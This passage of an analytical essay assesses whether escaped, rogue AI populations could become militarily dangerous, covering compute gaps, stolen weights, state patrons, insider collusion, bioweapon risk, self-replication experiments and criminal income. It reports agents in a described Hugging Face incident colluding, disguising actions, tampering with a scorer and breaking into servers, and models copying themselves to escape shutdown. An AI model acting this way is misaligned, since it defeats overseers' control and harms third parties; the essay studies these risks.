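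The arithmetic supports Ngo's view if the slowdown is short. A population with 1 per cent of the leading developer's hardware that doubled every year would need almost seven years to catch up, even if the developer bought no more chips. Companies that paused training could also use their existing chips for defence. The danger grows if the pause lasts many years, or if the rogue copies find much more efficient ways to train models, because they would then be the only ones still advancing the state of the art.

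No such pause exists yet. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei urged the industry on 12 September 2026 to improve its models more slowly, at a time when METR was measuring how much AI development at Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, rejected it, according to The Indian Express.

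Rogue copies might also use other people's research instead of doing their own. A population good enough at breaking into computers could steal newer weights from a developer, or it could use open-weight models, which Epoch AI describes as not too far behind in quality. Segerie similarly argued in 2024 that volunteers and companies around the world would keep finding ways to shrink models and run them on cheaper hardware, and that rogue agents would benefit without doing the work. This is a serious problem for the claim that rogue AI would fall ever further behind, because as long as developers keep publishing weights, a rogue population's models need not lag much more than the best open ones do.

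Theft does much less to relieve the shortage of hardware. A large new model needs many powerful chips to run even one copy (Wijk once sketched a case that took 160 H100s), so a population spread over weak devices could steal such a model and be unable to run it. Switching models also puts the copies' goals at risk. Someone else trained the new model, so it may not share the old model's aims, or may refuse to continue its work. In Ånestrand's story, most rogue copies switch to Agent-2 within months, which assumes that this problem is easy to solve.

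Defenders might not use their advantage. Developers use their chips for training runs and paying customers, and have no obvious commercial reason to hunt rogue copies on other people's machines. Segerie doubted that governments would react in time, because rules against rogue agents would also burden useful AI. Others in the debate added that a rogue population that did no visible harm might provoke no response. Ngo thought the response would depend on scale, and that large operations would attract attention.

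However, defenders would not need to commit much of their hardware. In the table above, the leading developer could match the rogue population's entire computing power with 0.5 per cent of its own after one year, and with about 0.13 per cent after three. Equal computing power doesn't guarantee a successful defence, because an attacker has to find only one unprotected system among all those that defenders look after. But the share of lawful AI needed for defence shrinks as long as the gap keeps growing.

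Ngo compared worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme during a race between the United States and China to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. The smaller programme would fall further behind, and the two big powers could deal with it if they ever settled their own rivalry. The comparison supports the sceptical view of the relative ceiling, but North Korea has nuclear weapons despite having a tiny fraction of either country's wealth. Similarly, a rogue population's share of the world's AI can fall every year while the harm it can do increases, because more efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies, or better ones.

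## The case that a small population could be dangerous enough

If a few hundred copies could help cause a catastrophe, neither ceiling would be a good guide to the danger. People who think this is possible mostly have in mind that a small population could help somebody build a cheap weapon of mass destruction, find a patron with money or an army, or get help from copies still running inside an AI company. In each case the population would need a partner, so only the harm that the partner could not have done alone should count.

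### Cheap weapons

Nuclear and biological weapons could kill millions of people, but their cost and difficulty have so far kept them largely in the hands of states. AI could lower that barrier, more so for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A nuclear weapon needs enriched material and heavy industry, which advice cannot replace. Expertise is a much larger part of what a biological weapon requires, so an AI that supplies it removes more of the difficulty.

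Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money. But its attempts to make biological weapons failed, largely because its members did not understand what they were working with. Proponents of the cheap-weapons view argue that a capable AI would have told them what they were doing wrong.

Much of the knowledge that helps a medical researcher would also help an attacker, so a model could be dangerous even if its developers never trained it for weapons work. The cost of reaching any given level of AI also falls every year, so almost anyone will later be able to run models with abilities that only the leading companies' models have today. Similarly, governments once controlled strong cryptography as a strategic technology, but lost that control as computers became cheap.

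Giving advice takes few chips. Even a botnet like Kimwolf could in theory run about 400 of Karnofsky's human-level AI workers. The models that fit on household devices today are much weaker, but if they reached that level, 400 specialists running around the clock would be more than enough to advise a weapons programme.

It is less clear why the AI would have to be rogue. A terrorist group can already download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. A rogue population could, on its own initiative, look for people willing to act and find new ones if the police arrested the first. It might also have a stolen model better than any the group could download. But if open-weight models become good enough to help such groups by themselves, cheap weapons will be a danger even if no AI ever escapes.

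One successful attack could reach the second level of military significance by causing a national emergency, perhaps in many countries at once. A believable threat to repeat it might reach the fourth level without any sustained conflict, because governments might give in. In Ånestrand's fictional timeline, a terrorist organisation uses a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to develop a pathogen, planning to hold millions of people to ransom.

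Even in that story, the group needs several months, because its equipment is outdated and experiments are slow. Adding copies would not help much, since they would all be waiting for the same laboratory. The population would also need hired people or robots to do the work, and any of the people might make mistakes or talk to the police. Armed drones have a similar limit, because somebody has to manufacture them in large numbers even if better software could let them find targets without a pilot. These delays give the authorities time to discover a planned attack, though they don't make one impossible.

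### What mass killing would require

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises governments on security, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

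Vermeer's team thought that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be.

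The RAND authors could not rule out extinction by disease. They called the release of such gases a true extinction threat but were unsure what AI would contribute to it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. In every scenario, the AI would need all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
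- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

A small population would find the second and fourth especially hard. But causing extinction is much harder than defeating a state. A disease that killed 1 per cent of people would cause about 80 million deaths, and a government could fall long before all its citizens had died. RAND's findings therefore provide little evidence about whether a small population could be militarily significant.

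The requirement to run without people does matter at lower levels of harm, however. RAND researchers quoted in The Sociable say the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. A rogue population that wanted to survive would then have good reason to threaten mass killing but little reason to carry it out. One whose goal was destruction might carry it out even if that led to its own shutdown.

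Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, and that past genocides show that killing a population one controls takes little technology. That is a reasonable criticism of a study about extinction, but it applies only once an AI has control, and a small population of AIs would have to gain that control while people were trying to destroy it.

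### Defences against engineered disease

In the darker ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) that the scenario gives this AI nearly godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences about where they are now. He argues that public health could improve along with AI.

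His defences include cleaner indoor air, tests that quickly tell people they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. Buterin suggests that these might cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which together make

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it. Buterin estimates a cut of about 10- to 20-fold, and at the lower end measles would still spread. The effects also multiply this way only if the measures work independently and nearly everyone has them. Constant genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would also help, by detecting a new disease that spread quietly before it made people ill.

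Buterin admits that such defences would work only if local authorities outside the AI's control ran physical security, and if the AI could neither disable every country's defences at once by hacking nor persuade people that they need none. These conditions would be hard to meet against the dominant AI of *AI 2027*, the scenario Buterin was answering. A small rogue population would have much less chance of undermining them, so the case for defence is stronger here than in that scenario.

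However, Buterin concedes that many of his defensive measures may be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, and he relies on the scenario's assumption that technology will advance enormously by 2030. A group that built a weapon in 2027 would face the ventilation and hospitals that exist in 2027. Buterin also expects that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. A small population has no such position to lose, so it might take the risk.

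### Patrons

A wealthy person, a criminal group or a state could give a rogue population hardware, money and armed protection. Copies in a protected data centre would not have to hide, so their removal rate could stay close to zero while the protection lasted. A state could also give them legal standing. Frederico's *The Fugitive Model* describes a model being incorporated in a friendly country, after which shutting it down on a foreign server would become a diplomatic incident. No state has offered legal standing to a rogue AI. In Ånestrand's story, many countries make it a crime to pay or help rogue AIs, while a few welcome the extra workers.

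A patron might back rogue AI instead of renting lawful AI because lawful services refuse some kinds of work and can report the customer. A state that could not buy or train a leading model might accept a stolen one that came with its own aims. It might also want cyberattacks that nobody could trace back to it. Ånestrand gives this attraction and two others: rogue copies take risks that human operators would avoid, and they cover part of their own costs. An armed group could use the copies as programmers and planners, whom it would struggle to recruit.

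The level a population could reach depends on its patron. With a criminal gang, it would mostly stay at the first level and occasionally reach the second by attacking infrastructure. An insurgency like al-Shabaab already operates at the third, and could supply the fighters that a population with the same budget would lack. A large state might reach the fourth, but mostly with power it already had. If a state spends $10 billion a year on its military, a population with an income of $200 million a year would add only 2 per cent to that budget. To make a larger difference, the population would have to bring something the state could not buy, such as a new weapon or unusual skill at breaking into computers.

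Patrons are also dangerous to rely on. A patron that owns the machines can switch them off, retrain a copy to be more obedient, or give the population up in return for money or political favours. A gang leader or billionaire can go to prison. Suppose that each patron has a 20 per cent chance of being lost in one of these ways each year. A single patron would then have about a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years, and the chance that at least one of three independent patrons lasted that long would be about 70 per cent. But each additional patron is somebody else who knows where copies are running. Other governments can also threaten a state patron's cities and economy, while copies scattered across hijacked machines have no cities or economy to threaten.

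A population that accepts a patron's protection stops being rogue if the patron can shut down every copy. If copies survive elsewhere, the two are closer to allies. The most dangerous arrangement may be one where the patron wrongly believes it has control, because it would keep supplying chips to a population it could not stop. A cautious patron would insist on being able to shut down every copy before it offered much protection, so the best-protected populations would often be the least rogue.

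### Help from inside a company

The compute penalty would matter much less if copies inside an AI company did the research, as they do in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. In that story, an AI called U3 evades its developer's oversight, and a copy escapes onto the internet unnoticed. U3 also develops biological weapons and recruits criminal groups and cults, which are the other two routes. It reaches the fourth level by the end of 2026, when it defeats the last human resistance. Nothing like that has happened, but copies inside and outside a company could divide the work in the same way at a later date.

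The internal copies would supply hardware and research. One per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would be more than 400 times Anthropic's upper estimate for a botnet like Kimwolf. That share would grow as fast as the developer's total, so the population would not fall further behind each year. Diverting that much might be hard to hide, because 1 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure is nearly $100 million a quarter. But the internal copies might not need to divert any computing power, because they could do the research their developer had asked for and pass on the results.

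The escaped copies could hold money, deal with people and run experiments without a developer reading their logs, and they would survive if the company shut down every copy it had. Together, the internal and escaped copies could reach the fourth level if the research gave them a decisive weapon or a much more capable successor. If the company found the internal copies early, the escaped ones would have only the chips they could rent or hijack.

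Some evidence suggests that AI systems inside companies might take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found it plausible that agents used inside these companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that works on its own without people knowing, and had a reason to do so. The assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

The Hugging Face break-in provides more direct evidence about cooperation. Wijk and Greenblatt, who took part in the 2024 debate, investigated it with Ajeya Cotra. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. During its busiest period, over 90 per cent of the agents active on their shared message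 board took part. The participating agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Two details are relevant to whether escaped and internal copies would cooperate. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so copies of different models cooperated. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the message board handed its work to a newer agent with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. An escaped copy short of chips would have to hand over its work in much the same way.

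However, the agents were only trying to pass a test. Many had been given an impossible task, and cheating the automated scorer would have helped them all. Escaped and internal copies might not share a goal like that. Wijk and colleagues also cite a researcher who says OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances. None of these agents was working with an escaped copy, and the group sometimes broke down into conflict.

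A company can also find disloyal copies much more easily than a government searching the internet, because it owns the machines and can read the models' reasoning. The three investigators reconstructed much of the break-in during six days at OpenAI. But they had so much material that they had to leave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They didn't notice these copies deliberately lying, but weren't confident they would have detected it.

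## What AI agents have shown they can do on their own

To start a rogue population, an AI system has to get onto a machine that nobody gave it, set up a working copy of itself there, and keep running without a person to fix what breaks. Researchers have tested all three abilities, though mostly against easy targets. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case outside the laboratory.

### Copying onto machines they could already use

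The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an early set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. RepliBench splits self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a know-your-customer check, in which a seller verifies the customer's identity. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later scores for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

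RepliBench tests these steps separately, so UK AISI treats failure as more informative than success. A model that can't do the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. If replication took four steps in a row and an agent had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, though that may be enough if it can easily try again.

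RepliBench asks models to carry out the steps of replication. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, instead gave models a reason to copy themselves and watched what they did. They told each model that it was running as a service on a cluster of machines and had to keep the service available. An automated process then kept shutting down its copies. Adding more copies to the same service didn't work for long, because the process shut those down too, so the model had to set up a separate service to keep running.

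Of the 21 model versions tested, 18 launched at least one extra copy, but only seven set up a separate service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70 per cent of runs. A small Mistral model made new copies in every run but never escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80 per cent of runs but escaped in only 20 per cent.

These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The more lasting finding is that an instruction to keep a service running was enough to make most of them copy themselves. However, they already had permission to start programs on the cluster, so they didn't have to break in anywhere or find hardware.

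### Breaking in first

In a May 2026 test, Palisade Research gave an agent the address of a server with one planted weakness and told it to break in, find login details, and install a working model and its harness there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

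| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
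| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

For open-weight models, the rates that exclude refusals are the better guide, because these models' safeguards are easy to remove. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the table did better than the larger one and can run on a single data-centre chip.

The copies could also make further copies, though less reliably. With the larger Qwen model, a first-generation copy succeeded against a new target in 9 per cent of attempts, and a second-generation copy in 6 per cent. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to the smaller model, running on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

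Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If an agent made one attempt an hour, succeeded a third of the time and never ran out of targets, it would produce about 56 new copies a week, compared with 0.1 a week in the invented example used earlier to illustrate growth. Copying time would therefore hardly limit a rogue population, but the supply of targets would. Every target in the experiment had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues also supplied the target's address, left out the usual defences and stored login details where few real applications would keep them. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, badly protected machines that can run the model.

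In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a University of Toronto prototype worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that represented a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm had to find its own targets, with no prior information about the network's layout or weaknesses. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

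Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but its copies kept returning to machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. It also exploited weaknesses made public after its model's training ended, taking full control in 41 of 67 attempts once it had read the published information about them. Defenders can stop a conventional worm by patching the few flaws its author chose, but an AI worm isn't limited to a fixed list, so they would have to keep patching new flaws faster than it learned to use them.

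As in Anthropic's October experiments on household devices, the number of infected machines overstates the number of independent AI systems. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model, so a real network with the same mix would have given the worm at most about five places to run one. On the other 28, the worm's harness had to send requests to a model running elsewhere. In the main experiment, all the inference ran on a pool of chips that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

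The worm also had help copying itself, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install its software. Guan and colleagues built tools that did most of the installation, and with these the worm started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. Every machine on the network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect or remove, and they used a fairly small model from 2025.

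The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, not exponential, and then slowed as the remaining machines proved harder to break into. Nobody was removing copies, so each copy must, on average, have been producing new ones more slowly from early on. The slowdown would have come later in a larger network and sooner in one with fewer weak machines.

### The Hugging Face incident

People told the AI to spread in these break-in experiments, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such instruction. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent must exploit it to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with reduced safeguards and did not intend them to have open internet access.

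ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the program through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents' communication had started well before the attack. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. By late June, agents had taken administrator control of that server. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but they decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased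 the notes. The managers in charge of the response did not realise how important the notes were.

Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part, and the number eventually reached about 1,200.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and the group came to believe that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the group's work over the next day or so was aimed at deceiving or tampering with the scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they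 had already calculated.

The attack and its discovery took less than two weeks:

- **10 July:** An agent found Hugging Face login credentials that were exposed on the public internet and shared them with the group.
- **11 July:** Agents discovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands on its servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.
- **12 July:** The agents extended their control to several groups of servers. Early that morning many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had ended their runs.
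- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out those that remained.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in.
- **19 July:** An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI made its involvement public.

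The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed nothing until eight days after the first commands ran, when the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It already had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests.

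The agents organised themselves to a surprising extent. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but teach the group something. A rogue population with copies willing to do this could test risky ideas and lose only the copies involved.

But agents in the group blocked each other's work and ignored requests to stop. Some refused to take part in the attack, and a few took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. One agent held back because it doubted the attack was allowed, then went ahead after another agent told it to. An outsider might therefore be able to disrupt such a group with false instructions.

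Training and circumstances also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and collaborative. In later tests, agents using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions were less than a hundredth as likely to attack the systems around them. A rogue copy would run under whatever harness and instructions it or its owner chose, so this result is much less reassuring about rogue copies than about OpenAI's products.

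The independent investigation relied heavily on AI analysts and had several other limits. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves. Their work covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the exceptions they note. The records were also incomplete, and the agents had tampered with some of them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised as something else. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, and every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better disguises.

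The incident did not produce a rogue population, since the models ran on OpenAI's chips at its expense. They used other companies' servers to run commands and store data, but they gained no income or lasting hardware. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models and locked away the weights. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first alert. If a company needs ten days to do this on its own machines, finding every copy on other people's machines would probably take much longer.

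Some of what the agents gained outlasted them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. A rogue population could benefit in the same way, because copies that defenders removed might leave behind passwords and other ways in for later copies.

Another agent, Alibaba's ROME, diverted some of the chips meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. This is closer to earning money than anything the Hugging Face attackers did. But Alibaba owned the chips and could take them back, so ROME was no more self-supporting than the attackers were.

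### How long agents can keep going

The Toronto worm ran for a week without human help, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days and passed their work on to others. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that it was not yet feasible for AI systems to operate autonomously for long, which is now out of date if "long" means several days. Nobody has shown an AI system surviving for months while paying its own bills and evading people trying to remove it. The worm faced no defenders, and the Hugging Face attackers lost their access within about two days of running their first commands there.

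The most recent evidence comes from UK AISI, which reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. Unlike the targets in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, this network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, had never taken over this network. The test still favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. It also did not require them to copy themselves or to hold on to what they had captured.

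GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, enough to rent one H100 for three and a half days at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. If a break-in at this price gave a rogue population the use of a single H100 for a week, it would cost less than renting one for that time.

For now, such a population would first have to obtain OpenAI's weights, because GPT-6.2 Astra is not an open-weight model. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap has stayed the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027.

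## How much money a rogue population could earn

No AI system has supported itself for long on its own earnings, so the best guide to a rogue population's income is what people earn from work that AI could take over, much of which is crime. Estimates of criminal income are more reliable than one might expect, because many victims report the crimes and most cryptocurrency payments leave a public record.

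### What online crime brings in

Internet crime reported to the FBI cost victims $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of this. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments and $3 billion to criminals who broke into or imitated business email accounts to redirect payments, according to IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints.

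Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, supplies most of the worldwide estimates. It estimates that cryptocurrency scams took in a record $17 billion in 2025 (Garcia, 2026, *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*). Chainalysis had found $14 billion of this by January and expected to find the rest as it identified more of the scammers' addresses (Investment Executive). Thieves stole another $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2025). Ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, collected about $820 million (*Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, The Record).

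The FBI's fraud figure and Chainalysis's three totals add up to about $39 billion. This sum counts some money twice, because many victims of fake investments pay in cryptocurrency. It also leaves out unreported fraud and most non-cryptocurrency fraud outside the United States. The true total could be several times higher, but $40 billion a year is a reasonable working figure.

Some much larger figures are poor guides to income. Estimates of cybercrime damage in the trillions, like the one Sourbut cites, normally include repair costs and lost business, which criminals don't receive. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) finds that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, but that year's increase came mainly from money flowing to sanctioned organisations. One Russian rouble-backed token handled more than $93 billion in its first year, according to Bitcoin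 Magazine. Most of that is voluntary trade, and skill at fraud would not give a rogue AI a share of it.

Human criminals already use AI. The FBI's 2025 report, the first to count AI-related scams separately, recorded 22,364 complaints with losses of almost $893 million (Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026)). Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints, and made up about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The real share is probably higher, since many victims can't tell whether AI was involved. A rogue population would have to compete with these criminals, who can use many of the same models.

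### North Korea's thefts

North Korea is the closest existing case of an outlaw group that funds an army through cybercrime. Its hackers have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, $7.4 billion of it in 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. A single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October accounted for about $6.4 billion of the 2026 total, most of it taken within 20 minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026).

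A monitoring team from 11 countries found that North Korea spends the money on its nuclear and missile programmes (The Star, *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, 2025). North Korean officials also used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions. In 2024, North Korea stole $1.2 billion, which was modest compared with its later thefts but almost five times Guyana's military budget.

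This income is very uneven. TRM Labs counts 100 thefts since 2017, and five of them together brought in $9.1 billion. The other 95 averaged about $39 million. In the first half of 2026 North Korea stole $643 million, nearly all of it in two operations in April (TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*). Unlike a government, which can wait out a bad half-year, a rogue population that rents its machines has to pay for them every month. Without savings, it would lose copies whenever it went too long between successful thefts.

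North Korea's hackers also live in a country that will not arrest them, so they can spend months on one target. Binance says its attackers spent months preparing, using a tampered developer tool, a fake job interview and the exchange's own internal AI tools, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). All of this can be done over the internet, so a capable enough rogue population might manage something similar if it could survive the months of preparation.

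### From stolen money to usable money

Companies froze $2.85 billion, or 44 per cent, of the cryptocurrency stolen from Binance. After North Korea's $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, they froze only about 3 per cent. Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* attributes the difference to stablecoins, which made up 54 per cent of what the hackers took from Binance. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, but the hackers swapped about $786 million of them for other currencies before the issuers acted. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and TRM Labs estimated that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets without an issuer.

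Coins that nobody can freeze are still hard to spend unnoticed. Two months after the Bybit theft, investigators could still trace 69 per cent of the money and had lost track of 28 per cent (MPost, *Bybit Reports Majority Of $1.4B In Stolen Funds Remain Traceable*, 2025). A week after the Binance theft, the analysis firm Elliptic thought the hackers had cashed out only a negligible amount.

The speed of the laundering led some people to suspect AI agents. The hackers were creating a new wallet every 30 seconds and making a transaction every 10 seconds. Elliptic found no sign of an AI making decisions and thought that ordinary automation explained the speed. If so, better AI would not speed up this stage much. The slow part is turning coins into cash, which depends on people. North Korea uses its own nationals abroad and helpers in countries including China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates,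 according to the monitors' report as quoted by WorldECR (2025). RUSI's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) also describes laundering that now relies on organised crime and physical cash.

A rogue population could hire the same launderers. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, a fifth of all the laundered cryptocurrency that Chainalysis traced (Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026)). The networks would charge a fee, and they might keep all the money. North Korea has agents abroad who can make trouble for a dishonest broker, and other gangs can threaten violence. An AI population with nobody to enforce a deal would be easy to cheat.

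On the other hand, a rogue population might need much less cash than North Korea does. Its main expense is computing power, and Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of inference and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency. Paying them directly would let it skip converting cryptocurrency to cash, which is the slowest step for North Korea. It would still have to find sellers willing to accept coins that investigators were tracing. After the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 addresses and asked cryptocurrency businesses to block transactions linked to them.

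Stopping a fraudulent bank transfer depends mostly on acting quickly, and most victims find out too late. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent payments and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent, according to Security Point Break (2026). The frozen amount equals only about 3 per cent of all the losses reported that year.

Victims also learn not to pay. The share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The gangs responded by claiming 50 per cent more attacks, and the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. Yet total payments hardly changed, with Chainalysis's initial counts at $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about a third, which would leave the copies in the earlier growth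 example with nothing to spend on new ones. Ten times as many AI criminals would probably take far less than ten times as much money.

### Paid work and self-sovereign agents

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues described a design they call a self-sovereign agent, an AI system that earns its own money, pays for its own hosting and carries on without its creator. They set out four levels of independence:

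1. A person pays for the agent and can stop it by switching it off.
2. The agent covers its own costs, but it runs in one place. If the hosting company closes its account, it stops, no matter how much money it has.
3. The agent can set up copies elsewhere and carry on when one is shut down.
4. It can also change its methods and code when markets or platforms change.

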